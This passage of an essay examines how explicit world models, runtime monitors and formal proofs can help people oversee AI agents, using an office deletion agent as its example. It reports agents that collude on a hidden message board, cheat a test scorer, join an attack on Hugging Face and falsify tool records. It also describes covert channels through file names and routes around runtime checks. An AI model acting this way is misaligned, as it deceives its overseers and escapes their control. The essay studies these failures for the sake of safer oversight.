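These were again single runs on public games. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agent, but a language model could still recognize a game from its screens.

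### Results on hidden games

GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 are less likely to be explained by exposure to the public games, because the Foundation tested it on hidden ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects a language model to a game. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. This raised the score to 98.6 per cent at the same effort setting, and to 99.9 per cent at a lower one. Neither harness required Astra to write a program that models the game.

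Astra wrote compact symbolic notes. One plan for operating a mechanism with adjustable arms reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify arms by colour. Someone who knew the game could probably follow this shorthand. However, Astra did much better when it could also use reasoning that the testers could not see, so an overseer with only the notes would miss much of what it relied on.

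In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote its own models. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

### When a model is worth writing

If capable agents sometimes write models without having to, developers could let them decide when one is useful. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compares several ways of making that decision. In one, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 could request a model from a second agent at any time. In another, the software automatically triggered a repair whenever the model failed a check. Automatic repair produced models that matched past observations much more accurately, but it scored 83.1 per cent on the public games, compared with 88.5 per cent when the agent made the requests. A model can reproduce every recorded move and still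 be wrong about the goal, and an agent can waste effort repairing details that do not affect its next decision.

Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison three times with four newer language models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Every combination of model and method, including playing without a program, averaged at least 98.7 per cent, so the remaining differences were in actions and cost. The two GPT-6.2 models used fewer actions when they had a program. The two Claude models did not write a program unprompted, but they used fewer actions with automatic repair. Cost is also becoming a weaker objection to explicit models. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 100 per cent on the public games for about $31 of computing. Less than four months earlier, Claude Opus 5 had needed almost $3,000.

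Other developers have succeeded with much simpler designs. *VISTA* (2026) prompts its agent to keep a revisable guide to the game in a text file and to state what it expects to see before each move. Wu (2026) reports in *Kepler* that VISTA scored 100 per cent on the public games and that an ordinary coding agent with an 11-line prompt scored 96 per cent. The winners of the benchmark's first milestone prize used a small language model that wrote short pieces of Python as it played, and according to ARC Prize (2026), they found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse.

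Wu's own system, which requires an executable model, also scored 100 per cent. Wu tried to measure how much the system contributed by running agents without its modelling tools, but all six agents found the tools elsewhere on the computer and used them, which invalidated the comparison. The search program Wu supplied for planning also crashed every time an agent ran it. This went unnoticed through five full evaluations because the agents had written their own replacements and kept scoring well. A high score with a modelling system does not show that the agent used the system as its developer intended.

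### Separating the agent that acts from the one that writes the model

The same caution applies to Rodionov's results. His first agent could bypass the component that checked its plans against the game, despite instructions in its prompt to use it. The July comparison did not require moves to go through such a component. The scores therefore measure how well agents play when they can consult a written model, but not how well they would play if the model controlled their actions.

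In *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), one agent acts in the game and another writes the Python model. The acting agent plans with the model once the model reproduces the recorded observations. If a prediction fails during a plan, the plan stops, and the system collects related examples before revising the model.

The system also counts the effects each action has had on each type of object in each context. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation should always have the same effect. If clicking a tile only sometimes changes its neighbour, the model must be missing a distinction. The system then suggests further tests of that action, even if they do not lead towards the goal.

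With GPT-5.5 at high effort, OPINE-World scored 84.3 per cent on the public games and Rodionov's verification version scored 65.6 per cent. The two systems differed in too many other ways to attribute the gap to the division of work.

Courtis and colleagues tested the counts separately, using Claude Opus 4.8. Removing them lowered the score from 78.4 to 58.2 per cent and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. In nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full system observed 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449. Both correctly modelled more than 96 per cent of the effects they had observed, so the reduced system's main problem was that it had explored too little. Replaying its own observations could not reveal this.

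The English notes in OPINE-World also helped. They recorded hypotheses that were still too uncertain to put into code. In a smaller test on five games, the system needed more actions and more rounds of programming per level without the notes.

### Reasons other than the score

The strongest agents can finish the games without maintaining an explicit model, so developers may need another reason to keep one. Saving actions is still a reason where mistakes have serious consequences. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can restart a level after a bad move, but the office agent can't undo deleting the only copy of a file.

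An explicit model can also help an agent prove that something is impossible. Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic World Model*, built an agent that first writes a Python model of a game, then translates it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. In one game, buttons move coloured tiles around, and the player must match each tile to a slot of the same colour. The agent worked out that every button only rearranges the tiles, so the number of tiles of each colour never changes. When the experimenters recoloured the only yellow tile, the agent could prove that no sequence of moves would fill the yellow slot. An agent without a model could try thousands of moves and still not know whether the next one would work.

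Pan and colleagues also created two impossible levels of another game by setting the move limit just below the minimum needed to win. In all six runs, their agent proved that no sequence of moves could win within the limit under its model of the game. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had coding tools, produced no such proof in 12 runs. But a proof about a learned model may not hold in the actual game. In two of the six runs, the agent had learned some rules incorrectly and proved a minimum that was too high. It corrected the rules only after the experimenters told it that a win in fewer moves existed.

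## What an inspectable model can tell an overseer

Nobody could have found the errors in Pan and colleagues' game models by reading the agent's proofs about those models. An overseer who receives a readable model of an office's files has the same problem. Before relying on the model, the overseer has to ask whether people can actually read it, whether it can describe the harms that matter, whether the agent acts according to it, and who wrote the requirements it has to meet.

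### Can a person read it?

Drew McDermott, who later helped to define PDDL, warned AI researchers in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) about the names they gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes McDermott's verdict: "He may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself." He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still found the claim convincing, a suggestion that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) also quotes.

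The office's `delete` action looks like this after the same treatment:

```
(:action G2
   :parameters (?x - G0)
   :precondition (and (G4 ?x) (not (G5 ?x)))
   :effect (not (G3 ?x)))
```

If the predicate `on-hold` is renamed `G5`, a planner finds the same plans. A reader can still see that `G5` blocks the action, and can search the model to confirm that no action changes `G5`. But in the original PDDL, only the predicate's name connected it with lawyers. The actual connection is in the program that fills in the initial state, such as a script that copies a field from the legal department's database every night. If the script copies the wrong field, the name `on-hold` is misleading. A reviewer therefore needs a note beside each predicate that explains where its value comes from, how often it changes and who can change it.

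Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. When programs beat human scores on particular tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than people at reading. An acceptance test can mislead people in the same way. If the office called its trial deletions on a copy of the disk a "legal hold safety test", people would take a pass as evidence about holds, even though such trials cannot reveal a missing hold.

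Latplan, a program that learns a planning model from pairs of images, uses names that can't mislead a reader because they have no meaning. *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) includes part of a model that Latplan learned from pictures of the 15-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame. The model has 200 propositions, z0 to z199, and fewer than 400 actions. Action a1 requires, among other things, that z16 is false and z36 is true, and it makes z60 true and z87 false. The model is valid PDDL, and an ordinary planner used it to find a shortest solution of 14 moves. But a reader cannot tell which tile a1 moves, let alone whether one of its preconditions is missing.

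Latplan shows people its plans as pictures instead. A neural network turns the 200 values of each state back into an image, so a 14-move plan becomes 15 images, and anyone who knows the puzzle can see whether each move is legal. This checks only one plan, not the rest of the model, and it reveals only harms that a picture can show. Screenshots of the office's folders would show that the contract had disappeared, but not that it had been on hold.

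Some world models are readable in a weaker sense. Li and colleagues distinguish language models that write a world model as code from those that serve as the world model themselves and describe the next state in words. With the second kind, an overseer can read every prediction but not the rule behind it. Li and colleagues cite a study in which such predictions were about 99 per cent accurate for single steps in structured text environments, but small error rates add up over a long plan, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. A correct prediction about deleting one file also gives no assurance about the next, whereas a PDDL action applies the same rule to every file.

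Even a model with accurate names may have faults that its readers miss, as Strobel and Kirsch's test of beginners showed. An office could estimate what share of faults its reviewers catch by planting some. Suppose a colleague secretly removes ten lines from a copy of the model, and the reviewers notice six of the gaps along with three real faults. If real faults are as easy to notice as planted ones, the reviewers found about 60 per cent of both, so the model had about five real faults and about two remain. This estimate is too low if the real faults concern things that nobody at the office has thought of, since nobody could have planted those.

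### Does its vocabulary include the harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could hack software. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board when they were supposed to be isolated. Redwood Research investigated the incident with METR. According to its summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one agent set up the board on a shared internal service after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. The agents used the board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

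Suppose someone who believed the agents were isolated had written a symbolic model of the test beforehand. The model might well have included an action for storing a file on the shared service, with the effect that the file is stored. To represent what happened, it would also have needed a predicate for what other agents can read, which the author would have had no reason to include. Every line of the model could have been true, yet it would have implied that storing a file leaves the other agents unaffected, because a planning model assumes that an action changes nothing except its listed effects.

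The office could have the same gap if it added a second agent that answers email and can list the files on the backup server. If the first agent can choose the names of its backup copies, it can put messages in those names for the second agent to read. The `back-up` action correctly makes `backed-up(?f)` true and has no effect that concerns names. Checking plans against the model would therefore not reveal the channel, and nobody could state the rule "the agents do not exchange messages" in the model's three predicates.

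An overseer can look for gaps in a model by listing possible harms before opening it, and then checking whether it has the facts needed to describe each one.

| Harm | Facts needed to describe it | Does the office model have them? |
|---|---|---|
| A file on hold leaves the disk | Whether it is on the disk, whether it is on hold | Yes |
| A deletion destroys the last copy | Whether the backup survives the deletion | No, because no action makes `backed-up` false |
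| A client's file reaches an outsider | Who can read each copy | No |
| Two agents coordinate in secret | What one agent can write and another can read | No |

The list includes only what its writers think of, so overseers also need a way to notice what it leaves out. They can compare the whole predicted state with the observed one and investigate any change that no modelled action explains. In the office, that might mean listing every file on both servers each night, including file names.

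That comparison needs genuine records. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified a tool's output in more than 96 transcripts, over 7 per cent of those the investigators had. The falsifications the investigators saw were easily noticed trials, and they did not see agents succeed in altering the source of the transcripts. But a single false record can make SAM drop a real precondition, so the agent should not have access to the program that records the traces.

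The investigation covered one week of activity and did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. It shows that agents can use an action for a purpose its designers had not considered, but not how often agents elsewhere do so.

### Does the agent act by it?

A model can constrain an agent in different degrees, and an overseer can draw different conclusions from each.

| Arrangement | What an overseer can conclude | What stays open |
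|---|---|---|
| The agent can take only modelled actions, in plans that a planner finds | A rule proved for the model holds for every plan, if the model is accurate | Effects missing from the model, and faults in the program that carries out the plan |
| The agent proposes any action, and a runtime check allows or refuses it | No action that the check recognizes as forbidden went ahead | Harm from a series of permitted actions, and actions the check misjudges |
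| The agent has a model and may consult it | What the model's author expected to happen | Whether the agent followed the model at all |

The firm would bind the office agent to its model by giving it no command line and no password for the disk. The agent would only output plans made of `back-up` and `delete` steps, and a separate program would carry them out. The proof that no sequence of these actions removes a file on hold would then cover every plan, including plans for requests that nobody had foreseen. However, the agent couldn't rename a file or compress a folder until someone added that action to the model. Users will find this annoying, and the easy solution is to give the agent a command line, but the proof would then no longer cover everything the agent can do.

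Runtime monitoring leaves the agent more freedom. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safety methods for language-model agents and called runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on these agents. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

In a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, a check blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. They kept finding other unsafe routes. Repeated attempts explain part of this result. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts during a task and the check has a 94 per cent chance of stopping each one, at least one gets through about 46 per cent of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46). If the check stops all ten, the agent may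 never finish the task.

In the office, a check that refuses `delete(contract)` might still allow the agent to move the contract to a temporary folder that the system empties every Friday. To refuse the move, the check would have to predict that the contract will be deleted on Friday, which requires a model that includes the emptying of the folder. A list of forbidden commands can be enough to check single actions, but not their consequences. Checking those requires a world model, and the check will miss any consequence that depends on something the model leaves out.

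The finding about transactions comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies will probably produce substantially different figures.

When an agent keeps a model alongside its other tools, as Rodionov's first agent could, the model is evidence of what somebody or something expected. An overseer can still use it to find actions worth investigating, such as when the agent deletes a file without backing it up and a planner using the model would have made a backup first. But a long record of agreement between the agent and such a planner doesn't limit what the agent does next. According to Li and colleagues, many language-model agents have no explicit model to compare with and go directly from what they observe to an action.

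### Who writes the requirements?

The Remote Agent's plan checker had its own requirements, which spacecraft engineers reviewed. If an AI system writes both the model and the requirements, both can omit the same rule, so a successful check shows only that the two agree.

The people with authority over a rule should therefore write it. In the office, the lawyers would write that no file on hold may leave the disk. But a program can check this rule only once it is expressed in the model's predicates, which the AI system chose. The system may have defined `on-hold` as "the hold field in the document system is set", when the lawyers meant "we have ordered people to keep it". A proof that no action removes a file for which `on-hold` is true would then be correct, but it would not cover a file that the lawyers ordered people to keep if its hold field was never set.

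The lawyers need to approve the definition of `on-hold` as well as the rule. Most of them won't read PDDL, but they can decide whether particular files are on hold, such as a file that a lawyer ordered held by telephone this morning, a file in a folder that is on hold, or a draft of a document that is on hold. The office can then compare their answers with the values the system would give `on-hold`. Dantas and colleagues rank this kind of translation, from requirements into formal statements that keep their meaning, among the most important open problems in making agents safe.

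### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' "Guaranteed Safe AI" is the most ambitious plan for using explicit models. It has three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Because the world model can include uncertainty, the result may be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a yes or no.

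Suppose that in the office example one backup in 10,000 is unreadable, the agent deletes 2,000 files a year, and the specification requires the probability of losing any file in a year to be below 1 per cent. If failures are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the verifier rejects the agent. The developers then add a step that tries to restore each backup before the deletion and detects 99 per cent of the unreadable ones. This reduces the risk for each deletion to one in a million and the yearly risk to about 0.2 per cent, so the verifier accepts the new version.

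The proof would be sound, but its conclusion depends on the assumption that backups fail independently. If they are all on one server with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, a single failure could destroy every deleted file. An auditor who reads the world model can find this assumption and challenge it.

In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to pursue this approach. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that uses world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The original plan was to develop languages and tools for writing models and proofs, use machine learning to help produce them, and run trials in particular industries. The wider field was still far from this goal in May 2026, when Dantas and colleagues searched the literature and found no system that gives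 formally grounded safety guarantees for a language-model agent's entire task.

The most common objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough, especially when it includes people and other AI systems. Supporters can answer that a guarantee for a power grid or a delivery network does not need a model of everything. The model can also be deliberately pessimistic. If nobody knows whether the backup service copies deletions, the model can allow for both possibilities, and the verifier will accept only plans that are safe either way. This works for uncertainties the model's author has thought of. The agents' message board would have been outside the model, so pessimism about the modelled facts would not have covered it. A very pessimistic model also rules out most useful plans, much as SAM's cautious models sometimes left the planner without a solution.

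A similar objection to the specification is that "harm" has no mathematical definition. A narrow task may not need one, since a rule such as "no file on hold leaves the disk" is precise once the lawyers have settled what a hold is. But the specification then protects people only from the harms it lists. In areas such as medicine, where MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed, experts may not be able to agree on a specification.

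Developers may also reject the restrictions, because an agent that can act only with a proof will be slower and less versatile than one that needs no proof. The owners of a power station might accept those limits, but a company selling a general assistant probably would not. Legal requirements could lead the company to accept them, but would not help if the world model needed for the proof did not exist.

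### Proof is getting cheaper

The objection that proofs about real software take too much work is now much weaker. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took 20 person-years.

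The project took its requirements from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs libraries on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether they crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure, which covers far more inputs than anyone could test. While writing the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of random testing had missed.

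The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or around 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. A small proof checker confirms each step, so a person has to read only the statement that Claude proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) is a more extreme case. In 11 days Claude wrote 13 million lines, including 29,500 intermediate theorems, and the proof checker accepted them. The theorem itself fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

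Using an old test as the specification partly solves the problem of who writes the requirements, since people had chosen what to test before Claude began. It also limits what the proofs establish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways of calling the libraries and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library could pass and still return wrong answers. In one case, the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard for its data format.

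Even these proofs depend on a world model, a formal description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. But engineers design processors to match a written definition of what each instruction does, so the description is likely to be accurate. The office has no such definition of how its lawyers order holds or how its supplier runs the backup service.

Proofs that take less work to produce could still close some of the gaps between a model and an agent's actions. The office could ask for a proof that the program carrying out its plans never deletes a file unless the plan includes that deletion and the records show no hold. It could also replace VAL with a validator proved correct, as Abdulaziz and Lammich recommended. Ruling out a deadlock like the Remote Agent's would need a further advance, because the new proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

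The overseer still has to check whether the records match the lawyers' orders, because no proof about the program can establish that. As proofs become easier to produce, this check takes up a larger share of the work.

### Reading the network instead

An overseer could also try to read the agent's neural network itself, without a separate model. For years, researchers in interpretability, the field that attempts this, hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from that goal over the past year and now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

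One reason for the change at Anthropic is that what models write is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, overseers will learn less from an agent's notes about why it acts, and tools that examine the network's internal activity will matter more.

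Researchers have made more progress translating a network's internal activity into text than explaining it completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that uses two language models. One describes an activation, a long list of numbers that records the network's state at one moment, in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

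Latplan has much the same design as the language autoencoder. It converts an image into 200 true-or-false values, from which a network can rebuild the image. A planner can search these values, but people can't read them. The language autoencoder uses readable English instead, which a planner can't search.

The descriptions may also be wrong, because training does not directly reward faithfulness. A description could contain a false detail that the second model ignores when it reconstructs the numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

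Checking a world model and reading an agent's internal activity detect different failures. If the office agent mistakenly believes that the backup is independent of the disk, its internal activity will show no sign of intent to destroy data while it deletes the last copy of a file, but an accurate world model would predict the loss. If the agent is using file names to pass messages to another agent, the world model can't represent this because it has no predicate for it, but a description of the agent's internal activity might mention the other agent.

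An overseer could also compare the written model with a description of the agent's activity. Suppose the written model predicts that the backup will survive a deletion, but the description of the agent's activity at that moment refers to losing both copies. One of the two is wrong, and the overseer could find out which by restoring a test file.
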